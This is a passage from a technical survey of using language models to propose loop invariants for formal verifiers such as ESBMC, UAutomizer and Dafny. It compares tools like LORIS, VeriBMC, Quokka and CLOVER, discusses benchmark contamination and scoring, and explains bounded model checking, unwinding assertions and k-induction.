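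VeriBMC sends the model three lists of clauses: those that ESBMC proved, those it rejected and those it could not decide. Adding concrete counterexamples did not improve the results and often made them worse, especially with smaller models. Pirzada and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt distracted the models without adding much information beyond the list of rejected clauses.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, look for the mistake in the model's reasoning. One of their example programs starts with a = 0 and counts j upwards from 1 while j ≤ m, adding 1 to a or subtracting 1 from it on each pass. It asserts that a ends between −m and m. The model proposed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, that j ≥ 1 and that m > 0. All three are true, but they put no upper limit on j, so they don't prove the assertion.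 When told only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced its most useful clause with the assertion itself, which is not inductive.

The tool LORIS instead asks the model for a step-by-step proof of the condition that failed. In this case, the model wrote that the loop stops when j > m and then substituted j = m + 1. A separate language model session translates each step into a formula, here (j > m) ⇒ (j = m + 1), and Z3 checks it. The formula is invalid because m = 1 and j = 3 satisfy the left side but not the right. LORIS reports the faulty step to the model, which adds the missing clause j ≤ m + 1, and Frama-C accepts the new invariant.

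For each step, LORIS checks that the premise follows from the facts so far and that the conclusion follows from the premise. It then treats the conclusion as a fact, even if the step was wrong, so that it can find independent mistakes in the same proof. The translation is unreliable. Li and colleagues inspected 108 translated steps and judged 90 correct. A bad translation can produce misleading feedback, but it cannot make LORIS accept a false invariant, because Frama-C makes the final decision.

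With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs, using five runs per program. For 305 of the 445, the model's first answer was adequate in at least one run. LORIS solved the other 140 only after feedback. More attempts without feedback might also have solved some of these, since a run with several rounds gives the model more chances than a single first answer. Li and colleagues also compared successive answers with a correct invariant and found that 70.4% of GPT-4.1's revisions matched more of it than the previous answer had.

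Feedback on single steps did not help when the model was wrong about how the program worked as a whole. In one failure, the proof depended on the fact that a branch could never run. The model treated the branch as reachable and kept revising its reasoning about it. In another, the model needed to add a flag to its invariant to separate two cases, but it weakened or deleted the invariant instead.

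The gains in LORIS are compatible with VeriBMC's negative result. Pirzada and colleagues measured the effect of adding a counterexample to a prompt that already listed the rejected clauses, whereas LaM4Inv's baseline prompt had no feedback at all. The models also differed. VeriBMC used open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and counterexamples harmed the small ones most, which fits LaM4Inv's finding that Llama-3-8B gained almost nothing. A counterexample gives the model a set of values, but the model still has to work out which clause is missing. LORIS helps with this by locating the faulty step. None of these experiments compares raw counterexamples with LORIS's feedback on the same model under otherwise equal conditions, so the size of LORIS's advantage is unknown.

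### Training on failures

In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) use failed invariants to train small models that can run on an ordinary computer. They start with 1,600 verified Dafny programs and damage the correct invariants with 26 kinds of edit, such as deleting a clause, tightening a bound or introducing a syntax error. One edit changes 0 ≤ idx ≤ |items|, where idx is a position in a list and |items| is the list's length, to 0 ≤ idx < |items|. The edited invariant fails on entry if the list is empty, and otherwise fails after the last iteration.

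King and Koutavas run Dafny on each program with a damaged invariant and keep the programs that it rejects. Each training example contains the program, the damaged invariant and Dafny's error message, with the original invariant as the correct answer. One verified program can produce many examples. They also create simpler examples by removing an invariant, which the model must then write from scratch.

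The models were tested on 472 other Dafny programs that do not verify without their loop invariants. The base version of Gemma-4-E4B verified 8.1% of them with one attempt per method, and the best trained version verified 50.8%. Training on the same data raised Qwen3.5-4B, a model from a different family, from 9.3% to 53.6%.

Much of this gain did not depend on the damaged invariants. Gemma reached 44.3% after training only on examples with the invariant removed. Adding the damaged ones raised this to 48.1%, and training a larger set of added weights raised it to 50.8%, but neither increase was statistically significant. With up to five attempts per method, adding the damaged invariants significantly raised the result from 45.6% to 50.4%, but the model trained with them also had about seven times as many training steps.

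The trained models also gained little from Dafny's feedback during the test, although most of their training consisted of repairs. Allowing five attempts instead of one added 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points for the trained models, compared with 8.4 for the base version of Gemma. The trained models had fewer failures left to repair, and each training example showed only one correction.

### Do stronger models need this machinery?

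Wei and colleagues argue that filtering, recombination and backtracking were designed for weak models and become unnecessary as models improve. Their tool, Quokka, does not try to salvage parts of a failed candidate. To separate the effect of the design from that of the model, they upgraded Lemur and Clause2Inv to GPT-5.2, the model they used in Quokka, and Quokka still performed better. The comparison with Lemur is more informative because Lemur and Quokka also used the same verifier, UAutomizer.

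Other developers have tested their own tools with and without this machinery. The figures below come from different benchmarks, so only the two results within each row are comparable:

| Tool and model | Machinery tested | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopy, GPT-4 | Houdini | 383 of 469 | 293 of 469 |
| LaM4Inv, GPT-4-Turbo | filtering and recombination | 309 of 316 | 275 of 316 |
| LaM4Inv, Llama-3-8B | filtering and recombination | 233 of 316 | 214 of 316 |
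| LORIS, GPT-4.1 | filtering and recombination | 93.6% of runs | 93.1% of runs |
| VeriBMC, GPT-OSS-120B | simple comparisons and clause filtering | 431 of 499 | 428 of 499 |
| VeriBMC, Llama-3.1-8B | simple comparisons and clause filtering | 342 of 499 | 307 of 499 |

The LORIS and VeriBMC results support Wei and colleagues on strong models. VeriBMC's gain of three programs with GPT-OSS-120B may even be due to chance, because it solved 431 programs in the best of three runs and 428 in the other two, the same number as the version without the machinery. The LaM4Inv results suggest the opposite, since the stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, gained more from filtering than the weaker one. However, GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models in the LORIS and VeriBMC tests.

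The additional checks still help small models. Llama-3.1-8B solved 35 more programs with them, and 25 more even in the worst of its three runs. The checks took little time compared with the calls to the model, so a company that runs a small model locally to keep its code private has good reason to use them.

Wei and colleagues also examined 50 candidates on which Quokka timed out, all from the three strongest models they tested. Only seven were false. Another 23 repeated the assertion exactly or almost exactly, and nine were trivial, such as simple bounds on a variable. Deleting false clauses would not have helped with the 32 repeated or trivial candidates, because they lacked the fact needed for the proof.

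Quokka can also sample several candidates and keep the one that leads to the fastest proof. Its best results came with eight candidates. It still tests each candidate separately, so if two answers each contain half of the invariant, as in Loopy's example with the arbitrary input, Quokka succeeds only if the verifier finds the other half itself.

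## How much do language models' invariants help verifiers in practice?

Published success rates range from below 50% to 100%, partly because researchers count different things. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Program Invariants?*, Pei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to predict invariants from source code alone. They judged the predictions against the output of a dynamic analysis tool, which runs a program, records the values of its variables and reports the properties that held every time. The best predictions were about as good as the invariants the tool inferred from five recorded runs.

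Wei and colleagues object that this standard can accept false invariants and reject correct ones. The tool's own answers may be false, because a property that held in every recorded run may fail in a later one. A correct prediction can also count as an error because it is worded differently, for instance if the model writes a > 0 and the tool writes a ≥ 1, which mean the same for integers. A match also doesn't show that the invariant helps to prove anything.

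Later researchers used a verifier to check the proposals, but they still had to choose whether to count valid invariants, count finished proofs or measure the time saved. These measures can give different results for the same program. Suppose the recorded runs of the add-7 loop all stop within ten passes. The data then support x ≤ 73, which is false in longer runs. The candidate x > 0 is valid but too weak to prove x ≠ 700. The candidate x mod 7 = 3 completes the proof, but it saves no time if the model takes three seconds to produce it and the verifier can find it unaided in two.

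Studies differ in how they count a verifier's finished proofs. In *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted a program as solved by a conventional verifier only if they could extract an invariant from the verifier's proof and confirm it with an SMT solver. By this measure, the verifier CPAchecker solved 145 of 366 programs. Pirzada and colleagues counted CPAchecker's verdicts instead and reported 206, on what appear to be the same programs with the same time limit.

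### Quokka: many valid invariants, few extra proofs

Wei and colleagues tested Quokka on 866 programs with loops from SV-COMP, the software verification competition. The programs average 52 lines, and some contain several loops, functions, arrays or pointers. Nine models each proposed one invariant per program. The baseline was UAutomizer, the verifier inside Quokka, running alone. The measured times include the wait for the model's answer. An invariant counted as verified only if UAutomizer proved it within 1.2 times the time it needed for the original program.

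| Model | Verified invariants | Extra programs solved in 60 s | Extra programs solved in 500 s | Average time with 60 s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 5 | 0 | 41.9 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 419 | 5 | 0 | 37.6 s |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 487 | 13 | 1 | 34.2 s |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 500 | 11 | 0 | 33.8 s |
| o3 | 550 | 17 | 1 | 35.9 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 620 | 16 | 1 | 27.8 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 17 | 1 | 24.2 s |
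| GPT-5.1 | 694 | 15 | 1 | 23.3 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 | 22.2 s |

GPT-5.2 gave a provable invariant for 82% of the programs, but these invariants added only 21 programs to those that UAutomizer could solve alone in 60 seconds. With a limit of 500 seconds, they added one. For at least 20 of the 21 programs, therefore, the invariants only sped up proofs that UAutomizer could complete alone within 500 seconds.

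A poor candidate invariant can also prevent a proof that the verifier would have found alone. With GPT-5.2, Quokka solved 681 programs in 60 seconds. UAutomizer could solve all but 21 of these without help, so it can solve at least 660 alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, Quokka solved only 321, because it normally returns "unknown" when it cannot prove the candidate invariant, even if the program is easy to verify without one. Quokka's users would do well to run the plain verifier alongside it.

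Wei and colleagues say they focused on programs UAutomizer can solve within the time budget because they wanted to measure speed. That choice leaves little room for extra proofs at the longer limit of 500 seconds, but they take the small gain there as a sign that models struggle with the hardest programs.

The models helped more on programs chosen because UAutomizer fails on them. Lemur's developers had collected 47 programs that UAutomizer could not solve in ten minutes, and Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 24 of them, 19 within 30 seconds. Wei and colleagues also drew 50 programs at random from those UAutomizer had failed to solve in ten minutes, and Lemur solved 12. The random sample better indicates how much a model adds when a strong verifier has failed, although 50 programs are too few for a precise estimate.

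Asking for several candidates increased the gain, mainly at short time limits. With eight candidates per program, Quokka added 41 programs at 30 seconds, 25 at 60 seconds and three at 500 seconds. Lemur, upgraded to GPT-5.2, added 15, 13 and two at the same limits. The two tools tied at 250 and 350 seconds, with seven and four extra programs. Quokka's advantage is therefore mostly speed, and it requires running sixteen verifier queries at once for the eight candidates. That speed matters more to a developer who checks every code change than to one who can leave a verifier running overnight.

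The choice of verifier also affects the result. When Wei and colleagues replaced UAutomizer with ESBMC, the number of verified invariants from GPT-5.2 fell from 710 to 455, but the number of extra programs solved within 60 seconds rose from 21 to 30. Within 500 seconds, the gain was again one program.

### Invariants that repeat the assertion

The hand analysis of 50 timeouts helps explain why so many valid invariants led to so few new proofs. In 23 cases the proposal repeated the assertion, and in 19 of those the repetition was exact. Sixteen proposals were trivial or false, and five were strong but too hard for the verifier. In the remaining six cases the model proposed a true invariant, but the program's assertion was false, so no proof existed.

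One of the proposed invariants that nearly repeat the program's assertion comes from a loop in which x and y start at 0. Each pass adds 1 to y and then adds the new y to x. The program asserts y² − 2x + y = 0 after the loop, and the model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation rearranged. Wei and colleagues count this as a failure to break the problem into something simpler.

However, this proposal would be enough for a checker that uses only the three conditions. The equation holds at the start, where both variables are 0. After one pass, the left side of the assertion becomes (y + 1)² − 2(x + y + 1) + (y + 1), which simplifies to y² − 2x + y, so its value stays the same. The equation is therefore inductive, and it implies the assertion. UAutomizer still ran out of time, because in Quokka it has to prove the candidate by its own methods on the whole program. Some of the 23 repetitions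 may therefore reflect the verifier's limits more than the model's. Others, such as x ≠ 700 in the add-7 loop, are not inductive and would fail with either kind of checker.

### VeriBMC: how much of the score belongs to the model

Pirzada and colleagues tested their pipeline, VeriBMC, on 520 programs from five collections, four of which recur throughout this research. The Code2Inv suite, named after the reinforcement-learning tool that introduced it, has 133 small C programs with one loop each. The LaM4Inv suites add 99 programs from SV-COMP 2024 and 84 from a 2019 program-synthesis competition. Another 50 programs, from Clause2Inv's developers, need non-linear arithmetic. Pirzada and colleagues chose the remaining 154 from the latest SV-COMP, keeping programs with arrays, pointers and nested loops. They then excluded 21 programs in which integer overflow makes the assertion false, which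 left 499.

The best configuration solved 431 of the 499, or 86%. It used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, on a single server with four graphics processors, so no code had to leave the building. But VeriBMC calls the model only after two other stages have failed, and many programs never reached it:

| What solved the program | Programs |
|---|---|
| ESBMC alone | 114 |
| Simple comparisons generated without a model | 75 |
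| At least one invariant from a language model | 248 |
| Nothing, in any configuration | 62 |

The first three rows add up to 437 rather than 431 because they include every program solved by any of the five models under any prompting strategy. Language models account for 248 of these, or half of the 499 programs. This may overstate their contribution, because ESBMC solved 145 programs instead of 114 when Pirzada and colleagues ran it separately as a competing tool, using k-induction. That suggests a better-configured first stage would have left fewer programs for the later stages.

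Of the programs solved with a model's help, 65% needed one round of proposals and 85% needed at most five, although one took 171.

Pirzada and colleagues ran four verifiers on their own hardware. VeriBMC solved 431 programs, CPAchecker 282, 2LS 194 and ESBMC 145. On the Code2Inv and LaM4Inv suites, which have 316 programs between them, VeriBMC solved 305 and CPAchecker 198. Pirzada and colleagues did not run UAutomizer, another conventional verifier, but Wei and colleagues ran it on LaM4Inv's set of 316 programs, and it solved 299 within ten seconds. The two teams used different machines and settings, so the comparison is rough, but it puts VeriBMC only about six programs ahead of UAutomizer, compared with 107 ahead of CPAchecker.

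The non-linear programs are better evidence that the models help. VeriBMC solved 41 of the 50, while CPAchecker solved eight. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, UAutomizer produced a confirmed invariant for 29. SMT solvers have trouble with products of variables, and if a model supplies the right polynomial, the verifier doesn't have to search for it.

VeriBMC solved 85 of the 154 SV-COMP programs, and CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, solved 76. The language model's advantage came from the 43 programs that the other LLM-based tools can read, which have the simple loops most of these tools were built for. VeriBMC solved 36 of those and CPAchecker 19. By subtraction, CPAchecker solved 57 of the other 111 programs, which include those with multiple or nested loops, and VeriBMC solved 49.

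### Comparing tools on the same programs

The Code2Inv, LaM4Inv and non-linear suites have 366 programs in total, and most LLM-based tools can run on them. The scores in the table's first column come from Pirzada and colleagues, who took the figures for Clause2Inv, LORIS and LaM4Inv from those tools' own papers and ran the other tools themselves. The scores in the second column come from Wang and colleagues, who ran every tool themselves and used GPT-5.1 for all the LLM-based ones.

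| Tool | As reported by Pirzada and colleagues | As run by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clause2Inv | 356 | 345 |
| CLOVER | – | 355 |
| LORIS | 351 | 330 |
| VeriBMC | 346 | – |
| LaM4Inv | 338 | 342 |
| UAutomizer | – | 321 |
| PAL2Inv | – | 242 |
| Code2Inv | 210 | 205 |
| CPAchecker | 206 | 145 |

Clause2Inv and LORIS did worse when rerun with GPT-5.1 than in their original experiments, even though those used older models. Since a rerun can change a tool's score by 21 programs, a lead of five or ten programs in the first column is weak evidence that one design is better than another.

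The shared suites are also nearly solved. CLOVER, Wang and colleagues' tool, solved 355 of the 366 programs, and four other tools in the table solved more than 340 in at least one column. To better distinguish the tools, Wang and colleagues added 54 multiphase programs, in which the loop body branches and different iterations follow different rules. In one example, x counts up from 0 while y rises by 1 per iteration, then rises by 4, then falls by 4, then falls by 1. The invariant needs a separate equation for each phase, joined by "or".

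CLOVER asks the model about one branch at a time and, after a failure, repairs only the branch responsible. On the four-phase example, the model found the boundaries between the phases immediately but got some of the arithmetic wrong. For x between 5,000 and 6,000, it first wrote y = −3x + 25,000, then changed this to y = −4x + 28,000 after feedback.

CLOVER solved 35 of the 54 programs, followed by PAL2Inv with 29 and LaM4Inv with 25. ImplCheck, a conventional tool designed for multiphase loops, solved 22 in an average of nine seconds, compared with 167 seconds for CLOVER. UAutomizer solved 19 and LORIS solved 18. Using a language model therefore made more of these programs solvable, but two LLM-based tools with the same model did no better than conventional ones. Many of the programs CLOVER could not solve have remainders in their branch conditions, so execution keeps alternating between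 branches instead of passing through phases in order.

### Why one experiment reports 49% and another 100%

*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) measured how well models find invariants with little help. Each model had 50 attempts at each of 210 problems from a public set, all presented as logical formulas and known to have a provable invariant. A problem counted as solved if Z3 accepted any of the attempts. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 40% without guidance and 49% with written instructions on how to derive an invariant. Asking for a separate invariant for each of the three conditions and then having the model combine them lowered the score to at most 8%.

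Solved examples helped much more than instructions. When the prompt included two similar problems with their invariants, GPT-4o reached 76%. Combining examples and instructions gave 78%, but this figure leaves out the 53% of prompts that were too long for the model.

Some of the examples may have been too similar to the problems. In one illustration, the problem and the example both start with x = 1 and y = 0, and repeatedly set x to 0 and add 1 to y while y < 1024. They differ only in the assertion, which is x ≠ 1 in one and x = 0 in the other. The invariant "x = 0 or y = 0" proves both, so a model could solve the problem by copying the example's answer.

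At the opposite extreme, Bharti and colleagues paired Z3 with three of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. All three solved all 133 Code2Inv programs. The largest, o1, succeeded on its first proposal for every program, and o1-mini did so for 128. The average time per program ranged from 14.5 seconds for o1-mini to 55.5 seconds for o1.

This perfect score is less of an advance than it appears. Bharti and colleagues took their baselines from earlier papers and gave 107 as the previous best, but LaM4Inv had already solved 133. The result also depends on whether Z3 checked the three conditions separately, which the published listing does not do. VeriBMC has since solved all 133 as well, which makes the total believable, but there is no similar support for the first-attempt rate.

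Four differences between these experiments could account for the gap:

- **Benchmark.** Code2Inv is the easiest of the common suites. CPAchecker solves 97 of its programs with no model at all.
- **Prompt.** Bharti and colleagues gave the models the C code, while Akhond and colleagues gave them formulas in a solver's notation. Llama-3.1-8B never followed the required answer format for those formulas. In VeriBMC, which shows it C code and worked examples, the same model helped to solve about 150 programs beyond those that needed no model.
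- **Model.** GPT-4o is older than o1 and was not trained to reason at length before answering.
- **Feedback.** Bharti and colleagues sent Z3's counterexamples back to the model, while the 49% comes from answers written without any feedback. This may have helped o3-mini, which needed more than one proposal for 38 programs, but it cannot explain the score of o1, which needed no repairs.

No experiment varied these one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Wei and colleagues did vary the prompt alone. Adding two worked examples raised the number of GPT-5.2's verified invariants from 710 to 764, while asking the model to write out its reasoning lowered it to 639. But at 60 seconds, the two-example prompt helped prove 20 additional programs, compared with 21 for the plain prompt.

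### Have the models seen the answers?

All these benchmarks are public, so a model may have been trained on the programs, or even on their invariants. Pirzada and colleagues consider this likely for their five collections but did not try to measure it. Wei and colleagues argue that SV-COMP publishes programs without correct invariants, so training on a program does not reveal the answer. This argument is weaker for the Code2Inv and LaM4Inv suites, because many papers have used and discussed them.

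*Large Lemma Miners* (2025), on using language models for induction proofs about hardware, makes a similar distinction. Some of its test problems were first published for a different task, and their answers are unlikely to be online. Others were adapted from C programs whose loop invariants may be available. The paper treats the second group as the greater concern but argues that memorisation does not explain its results.

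King and Koutavas have better evidence against memorisation by their small models. Their Dafny test programs have been public since 2024, but the untrained models verified fewer than 10% of them, which would be surprising if they had memorised the answers. King and Koutavas also found no near-duplicates between their training and test programs. A larger model can memorise more, so the small models' low scores do not rule out memorisation by GPT-5.2 or o1.

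Contamination makes the scores a poor predictor of performance on a company's private code, which no model was trained on, though any accepted proof is still valid. Programs written after a model's training would give a fairer test.

The benchmarks are also much simpler than most real software. Kamath and colleagues started with 1,166 programs for Loopy and removed those with arrays, pointers or ambiguous meaning, which left 1,005. Of these, 555 had exactly one loop and one function, and 469 of the 555 had a true assertion to prove. Programs in the LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv suites average 18 lines. Quokka's average 52, about the length of one substantial function.

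Reporting the best of several attempts can raise a score slightly or a great deal. VeriBMC's score of 431 is the best of three runs that averaged 429. In the experiment by Akhond and colleagues, GPT-4o's score rose from 27% to 49% when it gave 50 answers per problem instead of 10. Counting the best answer is legitimate if a checker tests every answer, but a comparison with another tool is fair only if that tool gets the same number of attempts or the same amount of time.

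King and Koutavas note that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its API in 2026, so nobody can repeat the early experiments that used it. Newer models may also score higher than any model reported here. Wang and colleagues published their comparison in November 2026 but ran it with GPT-5.1, which was no longer among the strongest models by then. Further gains would barely show on the 366 shared programs, but would be clearer on multiphase loops and on programs that UAutomizer cannot solve.

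## What does a clean result mean when loops are unrolled only so far?

A bounded model checker can examine a loop without any invariant, because it checks only a fixed number of iterations. If it finds no violation, it may have fully proved the property, or it may have stopped before reaching an iteration that violates it. Developers need a further check to tell which.

### From a loop to a formula

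The following program takes an arbitrary integer n as input. Its assertion fails on iteration 1,000, provided that n is at least 1,000:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    assert i != 1000
```

The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* describes how CBMC, a widely used bounded model checker for C, removes such a loop. It copies the body a fixed number of times and puts each copy inside an `if` that tests the loop condition. With a bound of 3, the program becomes:

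```
i = 0
if i < n:
    i = i + 1
    assert i != 1000
    if i < n:
        i = i + 1
        assert i != 1000
        if i < n:
            i = i + 1
            assert i != 1000
```

The checker then gives each assignment its own variable, because as an equation i = i + 1 has no solution. Finally, it adds the requirement that some assertion fails. The symbol ∨ means "or":

```
i0 = 0  ∧  i1 = i0 + 1  ∧  i2 = i1 + 1  ∧  i3 = i2 + 1
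∧ (   (i0 < n ∧ i1 = 1000)
    ∨ (i0 < n ∧ i1 < n ∧ i2 = 1000)
    ∨ (i0 < n ∧ i1 < n ∧ i2 < n ∧ i3 = 1000) )
```

If the solver returns "sat", the value it gives n is an input that makes the real program fail. Here it returns "unsat", because i1, i2 and i3 can only be 1, 2 and 3.

At bound 10 the solver also returns "unsat", because i gets no higher than 10. The result would be the same if the fault came at iteration 11 or there were no fault, so it is no evidence about iteration 1,000. Bound 999 still gives a clean result, but at bound 1,000 the solver finds the fault and returns a value of n of at least 1,000.

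A small bound can also keep the checker from reaching the code after a loop. In the manual's example, a loop always runs 10,000 times and is followed by an assertion that always fails. With a small bound, every run stops inside the loop, so the checker misses the failure. CBMC has an option that lets runs leave a loop early, but a violation found this way may not exist in the real program.

Checking loops only up to a small bound has missed real security defects. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) put 89 known memory errors back into four embedded operating systems and checked the affected functions with CBMC. They started every loop at a bound of 1 and raised it only as far as needed to reach every line of code. This exposed 66 of the errors. Another five appeared only when they allowed more iterations or longer strings. Four of those five involved copying a string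 into a fixed-size buffer. One iteration is enough to reach the line that copies a character, but the error occurs only after the buffer is full.

### Checking that the bound was large enough

An unwinding assertion tests whether the bound covers every iteration. The checker places it after the last copy of the loop body to assert that the loop condition is false there. For the counting loop at bound 10, the condition is i < n, and the solver refutes the assertion with n = 11, which shows that some runs continue past the bound.

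If the precondition limited n to at most 10, no run could need an eleventh iteration. The unwinding assertion would then pass, and a clean result at bound 10 would be a proof for every permitted input. The exact setting depends on how the tool counts. According to the CProver manual, CBMC needs a limit of 101 for a loop with 100 iterations, because the program evaluates the loop condition 101 times.

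Tools report an insufficient bound in different ways. CBMC reports a failed unwinding assertion if the user has enabled that check. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), CPAchecker reports "true" only if it has fully unrolled every loop, and "unknown" otherwise. It can also start with a bound of 0 and raise it one step at a time.

Raising the bound works for loops with a small fixed limit, but each extra iteration enlarges the formula. If the program calls a function containing the loop in several places, the checker copies the whole unrolled loop at each call. In *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that ESBMC could not check unrolled code for the encryption standard ML-KEM, whose loops run over 256 coefficients, within ten minutes. It finished after they replaced each call with the function's contract,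 a precondition and postcondition that ESBMC checks once against the function's body. ML-KEM's loops have a fixed length, so the unwinding assertions can pass and the result then covers every iteration. For a loop whose length depends on an unrestricted input, as in the counting example, no practical bound is enough.

Developers mostly use very small bounds. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,005 verification set-ups from 24 open-source projects that use CBMC or Kani, a similar tool for Rust. Of these set-ups, 54% set explicit loop bounds, and the median of their largest bounds was 2. Most of the bounds still seem to be large enough for the inputs that the set-ups allow, because all 24 projects had unwinding assertions enabled and only two set-ups failed one.

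However, the software may receive a wider range of inputs than those. About 63% of the set-ups state conditions on the input, and an unwinding assertion covers only runs that meet them. If a set-up assumes that a network packet has at most two options, the assertion will pass with a small bound, but the checker never examines a packet with sixteen. Loop invariants could remove the need for a bound, but only three of the 24 projects contained any.

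### k-induction

k-induction uses the same unrolling to prove a claim for any number of iterations. It has two parts:

1. The base case checks that the claim holds in the first k states at the loop head.
2. The step case starts from an arbitrary state and checks that if the claim holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

If both the base case and the step case pass, the claim holds on every arrival at the loop head. The base case covers the first k arrivals, and the step case extends the claim to each later arrival in turn. With k = 1, the two cases are the initiation and preservation checks described earlier. Some tools add a third check, the forward condition. Like an unwinding assertion, it tests whether any run goes beyond the bound k.

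A larger k helps because the step case can assume more. *Using Dynamic Analysis to Generate Disjunctive Invariants* (2019) gives the example of a program that starts with x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2. Each pass moves y into x, z into y and the old x into z. The claim x ≠ y is always true, but ordinary induction cannot prove it, because the state x = 0, y = 1, z = 1 satisfies the claim and leads to x = 1, y = 1. Assuming the claim for three states in a row is enough, because the fourth state is always the same as the first.

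For the add-7 program, which starts at x = 3 and adds 7 on each pass, no value of k is large enough to prove x ≠ 700. The base case always passes, but the step case has a counterexample for every k:

| k | k consecutive good states | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 693 | 700 |
| 2 | 686, 693 | 700 |
| 3 | 679, 686, 693 | 700 |
| 100 | 0, 7, …, 693 | 700 |
| 101 | −7, 0, …, 693 | 700 |

For any k, the counterexample starts at 700 − 7k. The k states from there to 693 all differ from 700, and the next state is 700. No real run contains any of these states, but the step case does not include that fact. Unbounded integers have no smallest value, so a longer counterexample always exists.

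Adding the invariant x mod 7 = 3 proves the claim at k = 1, because it excludes 693. The weak invariant x > 0 also works, but only once k reaches 100. A run of 100 good states that leads to 700 would have to start at 0, which x > 0 rules out. With k = 99, the run could start at 7, and the proof would fail. A stronger invariant can therefore greatly reduce the unrolling needed.

*Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (Beyer, Dangl and Wendler, 2015) describes the same problem in a program where a variable s cycles through the values 1 to 4. The program's assertion concerns two counters and applies only when s = 1. For every k, the step case has a counterexample that starts with a negative s. With the invariant s ≥ 1, which an automatic analysis can find with little computation, the proof succeeds at k = 4. A more detailed invariant reduces this to k = 2.

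A checker must prove extra facts before using them to strengthen the step case of an induction proof. Beyer and colleagues found that ESBMC, as it worked at the time, used assumptions it had not proved. It gave arbitrary values only to the variables in the loop condition and left the others at their initial values. As a result, ESBMC declared a program safe even though its variable s could reach a value that an assertion prohibited.

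Language models can supply the missing facts. In *CIll* (2026), a model proposes helper assertions, and k-induction checks them. A failed check with a larger k often produces a longer counterexample, which gives the model more context for a repair. k-induction can also rule out some of the unreachable states that ordinary induction would report, so the model need not address them. VeriBMC, whose clause filtering appears above, also uses k-induction to check its invariants.

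### ESBMC ibmc: replacing the loop

With a suitable invariant, a checker does not have to unroll the loop at all. Pirzada, Bhayat and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling*, built a version of ESBMC, called ESBMC ibmc, that replaces each loop with invariants written by a language model. Their main example starts with i = 0, j = 0 and arbitrary non-negative values of k and n, where k is an ordinary program variable:

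```
while i <= n:
    i = i + 1
    j = j + i
assert i + j + k > 2*n
```

The tool labels the loop with a comment and sends the program to the model with worked examples. Here the model proposes i ≥ 0 and j ≥ i. The tool inserts both into the program as candidate invariants, and ESBMC executes the code symbolically up to the loop. The first-order theorem prover Vampire then tries to prove initiation and preservation for each candidate.

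The order of these proofs matters. Vampire cannot at first prove that the loop preserves j ≥ i, because i = −5 and j = −5 would lead to i = −4 and j = −9. It can prove i ≥ 0, which ESBMC adds as an assumption for the next attempt. If i ≥ 0 and j ≥ i, then j is not negative, so adding the new i to it gives a value at least as large as the new i. ESBMC retries the remaining candidates until a full round proves nothing new.

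This procedure adds invariants to a set as it proves them, whereas Houdini starts with all the candidates and deletes those that fail. The two can give different results when conditions are inductive only together, like x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 in Bradley's example. Houdini would keep both. ESBMC ibmc could not prove either one without the other, so it would use them only if the model wrote them as a single invariant.

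After the proofs, ESBMC removes the loop and inserts assumptions in its place:

```
i, j = any values
assume i >= 0 and j >= i
assume i > n
assert i + j + k > 2*n
```

The second assumption is the negated loop condition, which must hold when the loop ends. Since i > n and j ≥ i, i + j is at least 2n + 2, so the assertion holds. ESBMC can check this program completely because it contains no loop. If Vampire proves none of the candidates, ESBMC stops without a verdict and the tool prompts the model again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

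The replacement is sound because it keeps every state in which the original loop can end. In each such state, the proved invariants hold and the loop condition is false, and the new program allows every state that meets these two conditions. If the assertion holds in all of them, it holds on every run of the original program, however many iterations the loop takes.

The new program may also include states that the original never reaches, which can cause false alarms. Suppose Vampire had proved only i ≥ 0. ESBMC could then report a violation with n = 1, i = 2, j = 0 and k = 0. In a real run with n = 1, the loop ends with j = 3 and the assertion holds.

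In ordinary bounded model checking, a developer can rely on a reported violation because it occurs in a real run, but a clean result may cover only the iterations up to the bound. When ESBMC ibmc replaces the loop, the developer can instead rely on a clean result, which covers every iteration, but a violation may mean only that the invariants were too weak.

Pirzada and colleagues tested the tool on the 133 programs of the Code2Inv suite with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a cheap model even then, and a limit of ten minutes for most settings:

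| Tool | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| ESBMC, unrolling only | 16 |
| ESBMC, k-induction | 46 |
| VeriAbs | 73 |
| ESBMC ibmc, best single setting | 79 |
| ESBMC ibmc, all six settings combined | 101 |
| SeaHorn | 115 |

The published comparison credits ESBMC ibmc with verifying 101 programs, but it counts a program as verified if any of six combinations of prompt and filter succeeded. The best single combination verified 79, and only 39 programs were verified by all six. The 79 is a fairer figure, and still a large improvement on the 46 that ESBMC verified with k-induction. SeaHorn, a conventional verifier that computes its own invariants without a language model, did better than either, although ESBMC ibmc verified two programs that no other tool could.

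Without a filter, 67% to 75% of the model's attempts in successful runs contained parsing errors. A simple syntax filter removed nearly all of these errors, but with the longest prompt it reduced the number of verified programs from 74 to 62, apparently because it also rejected useful invariants.

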